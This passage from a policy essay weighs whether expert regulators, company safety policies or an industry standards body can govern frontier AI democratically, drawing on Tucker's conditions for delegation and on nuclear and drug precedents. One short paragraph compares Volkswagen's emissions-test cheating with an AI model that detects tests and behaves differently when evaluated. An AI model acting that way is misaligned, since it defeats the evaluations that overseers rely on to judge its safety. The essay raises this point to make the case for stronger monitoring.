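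6. The legislature must be able to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working. Tucker's warning is bank supervision. Supervisors insisted that they could not publish the condition of a bank, so nobody could hold them to account until one failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime. AI test results can be just as sensitive, because a published flaw may be useful to attackers. Letting a committee see them in confidence, as the imaginary act does, is a partial cure.
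7. Society must be able to reward officials with esteem, so that they care more about doing the job than about being popular. This is plausible for safety officials, although the public rarely notices a disaster that didn't happen.

An office charged only with keeping weapons of mass killing out of amateurs' hands might meet most of these conditions, though the fourth is most in doubt. An office responsible for "AI safety" in general would fail at least the first, second and fifth. Tucker thinks elected politicians should keep control of a field that cannot meet his conditions. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, adds that when Congress gives an agency conflicting goals, it "merely relocates" the conflict and damages the legitimacy of better-founded delegations.

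The conditions are strict, and respected agencies miss some of them. Money and Banking's own assessment of the Federal Reserve found that Congress had never put a number on how much financial stability it wanted, and that much of the relevant information was confidential. The assessment still favoured the Fed's independence. An AI regulator that missed one condition would not be unusual, but the Fed has had a century to earn trust and publishes an inflation target that anyone can compare with its results.

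Tucker also sets rules for how an independent agency should work. A committee whose members have equal votes should make the decisions, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion. If politicians can overrule the agency, the statute should say so, and they should use that power openly. A minister would break this last rule by overruling the office with an unexplained order to withdraw a model, like the one Anthropic described in June 2026.

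### Cars, drugs and reactors

Defenders can also point to older safety regulators that few people regard as a threat to democracy. American crash testing rests on a 1966 act of Congress that requires safety standards to be objective. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator buys and crashes some of them. In a frontal crash test, sensors in a dummy's head yield an injury score, and the car fails if the score is above a fixed limit. Governments could easily check AI companies' claims in the same way, by testing a sample of their products. But AI testers mostly lack an agreed score. They can count how often a model answers a dangerous request, but they have no settled way to convert that count into expected deaths.

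Products can also behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. University researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. An AI model that can detect a test poses the same problem. The equivalent of road testing is monitoring models in ordinary use, and a regulator would need access to company records to do that.

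Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the maker. Since 1962, American companies have had to show in well-controlled trials that a drug is effective as well as safe. They usually test it on a few volunteers before moving on to larger groups of patients. An AI regulator could likewise require evidence from the developer and widen access in stages. But a drug trial usually tests one drug for one condition at set doses. People use a general-purpose model for anything they can think of, so no series of trials will cover all its uses.

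Nuclear licensing is a less comfortable precedent for defenders of expert bodies, because appointed commissioners decided how much risk was acceptable. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to decide what was adequate. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The defenders can answer that Congress never lost control, since in 1974 it abolished the previous regulator, which both promoted and policed nuclear power, and gave the policing to a separate body. That separation would work well for AI testing, but the methods of estimating risk would not transfer. Reactor analysts can build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

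The United States has no statute that compels frontier AI developers to take part in testing, and the measurements used in testing are not settled. The European Union does have such a statute. The history of crash testing suggests that governments need not wait for the science before they legislate, since the dummy that became the American standard dates from the 1970s, after the 1966 auto safety act. A law can create demand for better measurement. Until the measurements improve, their weakness strengthens the case for limiting the regulator's powers.

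### When the measure decides the aim

Christiano's scheme depends on a boundary between aims and means, and experts can move it by choosing what to measure. Suppose two teams test a chatbot that gives medical advice. One counts dangerous answers per thousand, while the other counts patients who would otherwise have had no advice. Both teams do competent technical work, but they will probably make opposite recommendations.

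Tucker concedes that no neat line separates politics from administration. His example is American competition law, which has vague objectives. Some decades ago, judges moved from the Harvard School of antitrust, which worried about markets dominated by a few firms, to the Chicago School, which asked mainly whether consumers would pay more. No elected body had voted for this shift, which looked like an improvement in economic method but also changed which mergers went ahead.

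The problem also arises when citizens take part directly. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) discusses the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals with help from experts. Some participants felt that the experts were steering the discussion, particularly when the advice went against the participants' own priorities.

Defenders can reply that politicians could choose the measures too. A parliament could approve a short list of outcomes that testers must report, and require the testers to explain any change. Competition between experts would help, because researchers with different politics are likely to notice different omissions. This reply works for measures that somebody has thought to question, but less well for a choice hidden in the design of a test, which may go unnoticed for years, as it did in antitrust.

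### The argument from speed

Some defenders of expert bodies say that democratic procedure is too slow for AI. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with technology. Ter-Minassian reports that a commission in Brazil spent more than 240 days drafting a single AI bill. She sets out the argument that urgent, high-stakes decisions need experts, and gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' knowledge overrode public opinion on lockdowns.

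The pandemic shows that a legislature can prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance who may act and within what limits. In England, the health secretary made the lockdown rules under public health powers that Parliament had already granted. He could have ignored the epidemiologists, so the pandemic is a poor example of experts taking over. Rost describes an ancient version of this arrangement, the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus resigned as dictator after sixteen days, but modern emergency powers have often lasted much longer than intended.

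Tucker's rules for emergencies follow the same logic. If an agency reaches the limit of its powers in a crisis, only the legislature, or ministers it has authorized, may extend those powers. If the agency could lawfully do something that legislators never imagined, it should consult them first. An AI statute could let officials suspend a model within hours but require them to give parliament their reasons within a week. The suspension would lapse after a month unless parliament renewed it.

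The need for speed therefore justifies acting quickly under a rule, but not acting without one. It is also in tension with Majone's argument, because a regulator that keeps changing its policy to match the latest AI model cannot provide the predictability that was supposed to justify its independence.

### Whether overseers can judge

These safeguards all depend on overseers who can tell good work from bad. Rost calls the underlying assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. He asks what would happen without it if an AI authority far more capable than any human institution were given a constitutionally limited role, such as checking compliance with treaties.

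Rost compares an AI authority with existing institutions such as central banks. A central bank may explain itself badly, but its governor still has to testify, and politicians can appoint a different governor when the term ends, so one check can fail while the others hold. With the AI authority, the checks would fail together, because people who cannot evaluate what it did can make little use of explanations, hearings or penalties. Rost finds that it would fail four of his six tests in ways that better technology would not fix. Better institutional design, such as several AI systems that check one another, might fix two of the failures. The other two, which concern public justification and freedom from domination, would require new political theory.

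One could object that Rost's result is inevitable, because he judges an AI authority that people cannot understand by standards that assume they can understand it. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it only partly answers the objection, because he has defined the AI authority as exceeding human understanding.

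Rost's argument is compatible with regulators staffed by people and, if anything, supports them, because a legislator with good staff can question an AI tester much as legislators already question central bankers. But Rost thinks that checks may fail together wherever a system's abilities grow faster than its overseers' means of interpreting them. If the Model Inspection Office cannot work out what a model would do, its director can answer all of a legislative committee's questions honestly and still tell the committee very little about how the model would behave.

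Judging the office by results, as its defenders might propose, would be harder than judging a central bank by inflation. Voters see new inflation figures every month, but a body meant to prevent catastrophes may go years without a measurable outcome, and a decade without a catastrophe could be due to skill or luck. Parliament would have to create its own evidence. It could, for instance, pay a second team to hide a dangerous flaw in a model and see whether the office finds it.

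## The case that AI companies hold the power in question

Congress has not created an office with the power to block a model, so company executives usually decide whether to release one. Some people think the argument about democratic control should start with those executives.

### The right comparison

Where a parliament has decided a safety question, or was about to, it is fair to compare an expert body with an elected one, as critics of safety experts usually do. Elsewhere, closing a safety institute would leave the decision to the company that built the model, so safety governance should be judged by whether it gives the public more influence than company discretion would.

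Austin gives an example of that discretion. Explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's, Sam Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Dahl thought no expertise could settle this kind of trade-off. Altman may be right, and many voters might agree with him, but none of them chose him to decide. The consequences also reach people who never use his products. If a criminal attacks a hospital using the model with weaker safeguards, another company's stricter safeguards don't protect the patients.

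The argument is weaker where legislatures have acted. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is in force, though *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that the state still has choices to make about how to implement it. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but a company can still decide much of what goes into its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' own voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Legislators had good reason to start from what companies already did, since they knew it was feasible, but this meant that the rules started from terms the companies had written.

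A more basic objection is that firms in a market economy decide what to make without asking permission, and legislators step in when a product does harm. People don't regard film studios' freedom to choose their films as a loss of democratic control, so anyone who describes AI companies' discretion that way needs to explain why advanced AI differs from other products.

### A democratic greenlight

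Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former Biden adviser on AI, offer such a reason in *AGI and Democracy*, an essay from early 2024 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. AGI could reshape the economy, politics and culture for everybody, so they consider it plainly undemocratic for a few people at a few companies to pursue it on their own authority. They complain that public debate has been only about guardrails, the rules that make development safer. They want the public to decide first whether to build AGI at all, which they call a "democratic greenlight".

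They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can reject a technology. The precedent is encouraging, but cloning was fairly easy to reject because few people wanted to buy cloned humans and no industry had invested tens of billions of dollars in selling them.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still chooses the questions, and it is unlikely to ask one whose answer could cost its investors a lot of money. They expect investors' interests to prevail whatever a company's legal structure, and cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman but he returned within days. The episode shows that a board can have formal control without being able to use it. It is less clear that investors decided the outcome, since most of OpenAI's employees had threatened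 to leave.

A greenlight would be hard to organise. Lazar and Pascal admit that defining AGI can feel like "pinning Jell-O to a wall", and companies work towards it through a series of products, so there may be no obvious moment to hold the vote. Requiring prior consent would also reverse the usual presumption that people may invent things unless the law forbids it. Defenders of the greenlight can accept that presumption for most inventions and make an exception for one that might do much of a society's governing, but their case then depends on a forecast of how likely AGI is to do that.

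Their other, less drastic proposal is for governments to fund a "public option", meaning AI development in the public interest alongside private development, on a scale at least ten times that of existing American plans. Although it wouldn't stop any company, it would give the state some employees who know how to build frontier models and could tell legislators when a company's claims were implausible.

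### How companies set their own limits

Until a legislature sets limits, the main ones are those that companies write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies and that four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the most detailed. In the version of February 2026 it works roughly as follows:

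1. The company names the capabilities it considers dangerous. Anthropic lists four: helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams to make far worse ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research.
2. It sets a risk threshold for each. For research, a model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
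3. It tests its own models. Anthropic's staff write a risk report every three to six months, other staff criticise the draft, and the company publishes a version with some redactions.
4. Its executives decide. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the evidence is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. If their case leans heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway, the board and trust must approve it.
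5. It can change the rules. The same two people propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Of Bovens's three conditions for accountability, Anthropic does best on information. Most staff can read the unredacted reports and can report breaches anonymously. Anthropic does less well on debate, because its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic picks the reviewers, though since April 2026 the trust has had to approve its choice. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't judge whether the results were safe.

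AI companies' power to amend their own safety rules matters in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter tier of safeguards for the first time. That same month, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), it narrowed the tier's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible engineering. But Anthropic both wrote the standard and had to meet it, whereas a car maker could not rewrite a crash test that its new model was about to take.

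*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan from November, would have government agencies, rather than companies, identify dangers and set thresholds. The agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. This would shift discretion from companies to public experts, the people critics of technocracy worry about.

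### The promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

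In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

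In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. It also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold, and it conceded that the situation it feared, in which a lone pause makes things worse, had not yet arisen.

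Neither the public nor any legislature had a say when Anthropic withdrew its most important promise. Many outsiders think the company broke its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy did lead Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and the company kept them, so those who now treat all such company promises as worthless go too far.

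Anthropic's explanation also complicates the claim that companies hold the power. If it is right, each company can withhold its own model, but none can decide whether the world gets models like it. The companies have that power only collectively, and only a rule binding all of them could control it. Anthropic accepts this, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. A sceptic could reply that "our rivals would do it anyway" is a convenient belief for a company that wants to continue, and that outsiders can hardly check it.

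### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The companies have proposed their own designs for such a rule. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day after Trump's executive order on AI. Khan (2026), in a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that Altman was meeting congressional leaders that week and that two members of the House had a bipartisan draft bill.

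On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The industry would fund the body, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would provide oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

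The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that a standing regulator appealed to companies partly because it would be more predictable than the government's recent actions. The government had just imposed export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI for significant changes to a model before its release, and both companies thought this excessive.

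A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Li Jia of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn adds, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. These details come from anonymous sources. If accurate, they are better evidence of company power than any safety policy, because company chiefs both proposed the public regulator and helped stop it.

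By mid-September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December there was no public sign of a launch.

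SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not agreed whether it should also run tests itself, as the government's testing centre already does. SAFA would also write the criteria for which models need assessment. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round, and that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry. The people being considered for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former advisers to both Biden and Trump, though the founders had not yet approached all of them. Well-connected leaders might give SAFA more credibility in Washington, but it would still not be answerable to Congress.

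### What FINRA has and SAFA lacks

Hassabis and the founders of SAFA took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. It oversees American brokerage firms under the authority of the SEC, which must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Congress can question the SEC's commissioners and change the law that governs both bodies.

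| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | AI companies | AI companies |
| Must firms take part? | Yes, if they deal with the public | Not at first, later to release models in the US | Undecided |
| Public overseer | The SEC | The federal government | None |

Austin argues that self-regulation works at FINRA only because the SEC oversees it. SAFA has no such overseer and, with Congress deadlocked, is unlikely to get one. She may overstate how well FINRA works, but she is right that SAFA's founders kept industry funding and left out a public agency's power to reject the industry's rules. They had originally wanted federal oversight.

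The design has problems even with a public overseer. In July 2026, when a body with federal backing still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five of them. Three bear directly on democratic control.

Examiners struggle to stay independent when the companies they examine pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid agencies to rate their securities, and the arrangement did lasting damage to public trust in the ratings. To protect its independence, FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Some people still worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and that the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

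European and Asian allies would hesitate to accept a body funded by American companies as a legitimate judge of international standards. American voters would not trust it if it tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The British government faced the same complaint when it narrowed its institute's scope, but British voters can remove the ministers responsible.

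Testers' access to models currently depends on each company's goodwill. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement and negotiate again for each release, so a company unhappy with one report could refuse the next request. A broker, by contrast, cannot lawfully turn away an SEC examiner. The other two problems are how to protect findings that foreign spies would want, and how to measure danger when the science is unsettled.

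The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would address the conflict of interest by dividing the work. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund the people who define "safe" and "tested". This would remove the most obvious source of pressure but do less about expertise. Expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector, as the proposal notes, so the people who write the definitions may be past or future employees of the companies.

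### Private regulators with a public licence

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes the fullest case for private governance in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes a statute allowing government to authorise and oversee private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, and the body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. Government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

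Ball expects a central government regulator to adapt too slowly. He points out that companies now change their models almost weekly, and that some legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would therefore regulate the company and its practices instead of the individual model. A private body could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. According to Austin, the companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety.

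Ball's plan does much better than SAFA on the three questions about delegation. An elected body would grant the power, public officials would watch its use, and they could presumably withdraw a licence. But the plan would weaken democratic accountability in one way, by limiting lawsuits in exchange for certification. A lawsuit lets an injured person demand documents, question executives under oath and win damages. Limiting lawsuits makes sense only if the private certifiers are better at preventing harm than the fear of being sued. Competition among certifiers makes this harder to ensure, since a developer could choose the most lenient one, much as issuers of securities could shop for ratings. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but their effectiveness would depend on whether the government was willing to close down a popular certifier.

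The US Constitution may also limit such plans. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by the law scholar Kevin Frazier. Frazier thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI, but he asks whether private regulators would be lawful. American courts have generally let private bodies help regulate only when a public agency supervises them. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A purely voluntary SAFA might avoid this problem because it would exercise no government power, but then it could not compel companies to do anything.

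Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws the opposite lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that serves a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The plan for SAFA partly supports this worry, since three of the largest developers would create the body that decides whose models need assessment. In *Fear Itself* (2026), his Roosevelt Institute colleague Elizabeth Wilkins objects that companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power, with workers and civil society taking part.

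Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings in September 2026. Two years earlier, in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, he and a co-author argued that unless standards are enforceable and apply to everyone, some firms will cut corners to raise profits and leave society to bear the damage. Their example of a weaker approach was the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican signed. They thought it commendable but not enough.

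These objections are stronger against SAFA than against Ball's plan, which keeps a role for government. But his plan is also voluntary, so the firms most inclined to cut corners could stay out. He replies, in effect, that his plan should be compared with the status quo, in which the United States had few rules written for AI. Steele and Wheeler instead compare private governance with a statute that binds everyone. Their comparison is the better one if private governance makes such a statute less likely, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Company safety policies gave legislators in California and New York something to build on, whereas the White House treated an agreement among the companies as a reason to wait.

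## Whether acceptable risk is a technical question

Whoever sets the limits on advanced AI, whether a company, an industry body or a public agency, has to decide how much danger is too much. It is tempting to leave this to engineers because the answer involves probabilities. But it combines three tasks:

1. Choosing the harms. Someone decides what to estimate at all, such as deaths from an engineered virus, lost jobs or wrongful arrests.
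2. Estimating the risk. Someone works out how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Accepting or refusing the risk. Someone decides whether the benefits justify it.

Estimating risk is mainly a technical task, but deciding how much risk to accept is not. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a similar distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A regulator must first settle which harms are in scope. To set an acceptable level of risk, it must then decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safety measures, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the level.

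In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose building this division into the certification of AI systems. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. They call this a normative act. Engineers would then test statistically whether a system stays below the limit. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, and it covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about people trying to cause harm, so the engineers' part would be far harder to carry out.

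### Judgement in the estimates

Estimates are most reliable for events that people can count. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites at the time, could put the yearly chance of dying by lightning at about 1 in 10 million because there were records of the deaths. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to estimate this way. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), HSE calculated that plant failures had roughly a 1 in 1 million chance each year of causing an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. It then relied on the judgement of experienced people to allow for human error and other things it couldn't calculate, and concluded that the true figure was between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000.

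Analysts of advanced AI have less evidence to work with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI. Analysts usually ask experts to estimate probabilities instead, but researchers have hardly studied how well this works for frontier models. Analysts can also divide an attack into steps and estimate how much a model would help with each, but the errors multiply. If the estimate for each of five steps could be off by a factor of two, the final figure could be off by a factor of 32.

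People who estimate risks have to make choices, such as which experts to ask and how cautious to be. Other specialists can criticise those choices on technical grounds, but their expertise gives them no advantage over other people in judging whether a benefit is worth a small chance of a million deaths.

### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills one million people. That comes to 100 expected deaths a year. The model also helps doctors save 150 lives a year.

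A government that wants to minimise expected deaths would allow the release, because on average it prevents 50 more deaths than it causes. Another government might cap the chance of any disaster this large at 1 in 1,000,000 a year. It would forbid the release, because the risk is a hundred times the cap. Both governments accept the same estimates, and neither has made an arithmetic error.

Now suppose the analysts admit that the chance of an attack could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

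| Yearly chance of attack | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Fewest expected deaths | Cap of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 150 | Release | Forbid |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 150 | Release | Forbid |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | Forbid | Forbid |

The government counting expected deaths now depends heavily on its analysts. Even if they were 94 per cent sure of the middle estimate and gave only the remaining 6 per cent to the highest, expected deaths would rise to 154 and the government would reverse its decision. The government with the cap reaches the same answer across the whole range of estimates. But its ban would lead to 1,500 deaths over a decade, and if the middle estimate is right, there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that no attack would have happened in that time even without the ban.

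One reason to accept that loss is that a million deaths at once would cause further damage, such as the collapse of hospitals or a government. But the 150 patients a year are just as real as the victims of an attack, which is a reason not to accept it.

The government also has to decide what its cap covers. If it applies to each model separately, a hundred models that just meet it could together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. HSE made the same point about reactors, where the risk that matters comes from the whole family of plants. AI companies often measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed, because each new model looks little worse than the last.

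### How nuclear regulators chose their levels

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment. HSE admitted that people had until then tended to leave the question of how large industrial risks were to experts. Some of those experts thought that public discussion merely provoked objections. A minister told the Commons that HSE would publish a discussion document in the new year (Hansard, 1987).

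HSE did so in February 1988, asked for comments and published all of them that November. Another public inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992. The revised version gave these yearly risks of death for an individual:

- 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers should bear.
- 1 in 10,000 was the most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant.
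- 1 in 100,000 was the benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station.
- 1 in 1,000,000 was broadly acceptable, so that operators who kept up their precautions need not pay for further improvements.

Operators had to reduce risks that fell between the maximum and the broadly acceptable level as far as was reasonably practicable, taking cost into account.

HSE based the limit for workers on the risk that people in dangerous jobs already accepted. It then decided the public should bear no more than a tenth of that risk. That limit happened to match the average chance of dying in a traffic accident, but no measurement could have shown that a tenth was the right fraction. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its own limit for industry in general and adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought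 could broadly meet it.

For large disasters, HSE looked at other dangers the country lived with, including a chemical complex on the Thames and the flood barrier protecting London. It suggested that society would tolerate a yearly chance of at most 1 in 1,000 for a major disaster it had little choice about, but might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it could refuse. The 1 in 1,000 limit is much laxer than the cap in the invented example, but HSE had in mind accidents causing hundreds or thousands of casualties, not a million deaths.

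HSE, not Parliament, chose these numbers, but it published its reasons in language meant for the general public and changed its position after an inquiry. It also left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. An expert body can therefore propose a level of acceptable risk and leave the final decision to others.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on risks that people already faced. A plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby people's risk of dying from cancer, and the same limit applied to their risk of sudden accidental death. HSE put the average yearly chance of developing a fatal cancer in Britain at 1 in 300. Adding 0.1 per cent to that would mean an extra risk of 1 in 300,000, which is a stricter limit than HSE's benchmark for new stations. The comparison is rough, because the American goal concerns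 the population around a plant and the British benchmark applies to individuals. But it illustrates how two competent regulators can set different levels of acceptable risk for the same technology.

According to a later NRC paper, the goals were not a regulation, but they influenced how the agency decided whether existing reactors needed improvements. They also didn't cover environmental damage or the protection of workers, so a reactor could meet both goals and still seriously harm workers or the environment.

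### How AI thresholds compare

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments said they would identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts 27 countries and the European Union among the signatories. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody had published an authoritative set of thresholds by January 2026. Levy and Perl likewise find no major AI law or framework that gives a number for acceptable risk.

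Lawmakers have instead set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

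These numbers do not correspond to any stated level of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts possible compute thresholds by whether they are above, at or below the scale of the largest current models. A low threshold is more cautious but burdens developers of harmless models, while models just under a high threshold may already be dangerous. When the EU adopted its threshold, few models were above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU as above the threshold, though several others probably were.

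Koessler and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, not for deciding which models may go on sale. Even a crude filter can be useful, since anyone can calculate training compute early and fairly easily. But moving the threshold is more than technical maintenance, because it changes which companies have to assess their models for serious risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a recommendation to raise the EU AI Act's threshold tenfold, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change the number without full parliamentary approval. Parliament can still object.

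Capability thresholds, which companies mostly set for themselves, track danger more closely because they describe what a model can do, but they leave out how likely harm is. A model might be able to help an amateur make a weapon, but the risk also depends on how many people would try and how well governments could stop them. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these thresholds with American aviation, where the regulator allows no more than one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent safe flight and landing. Two AI companies with identical capability thresholds could accept very different chances of disaster, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

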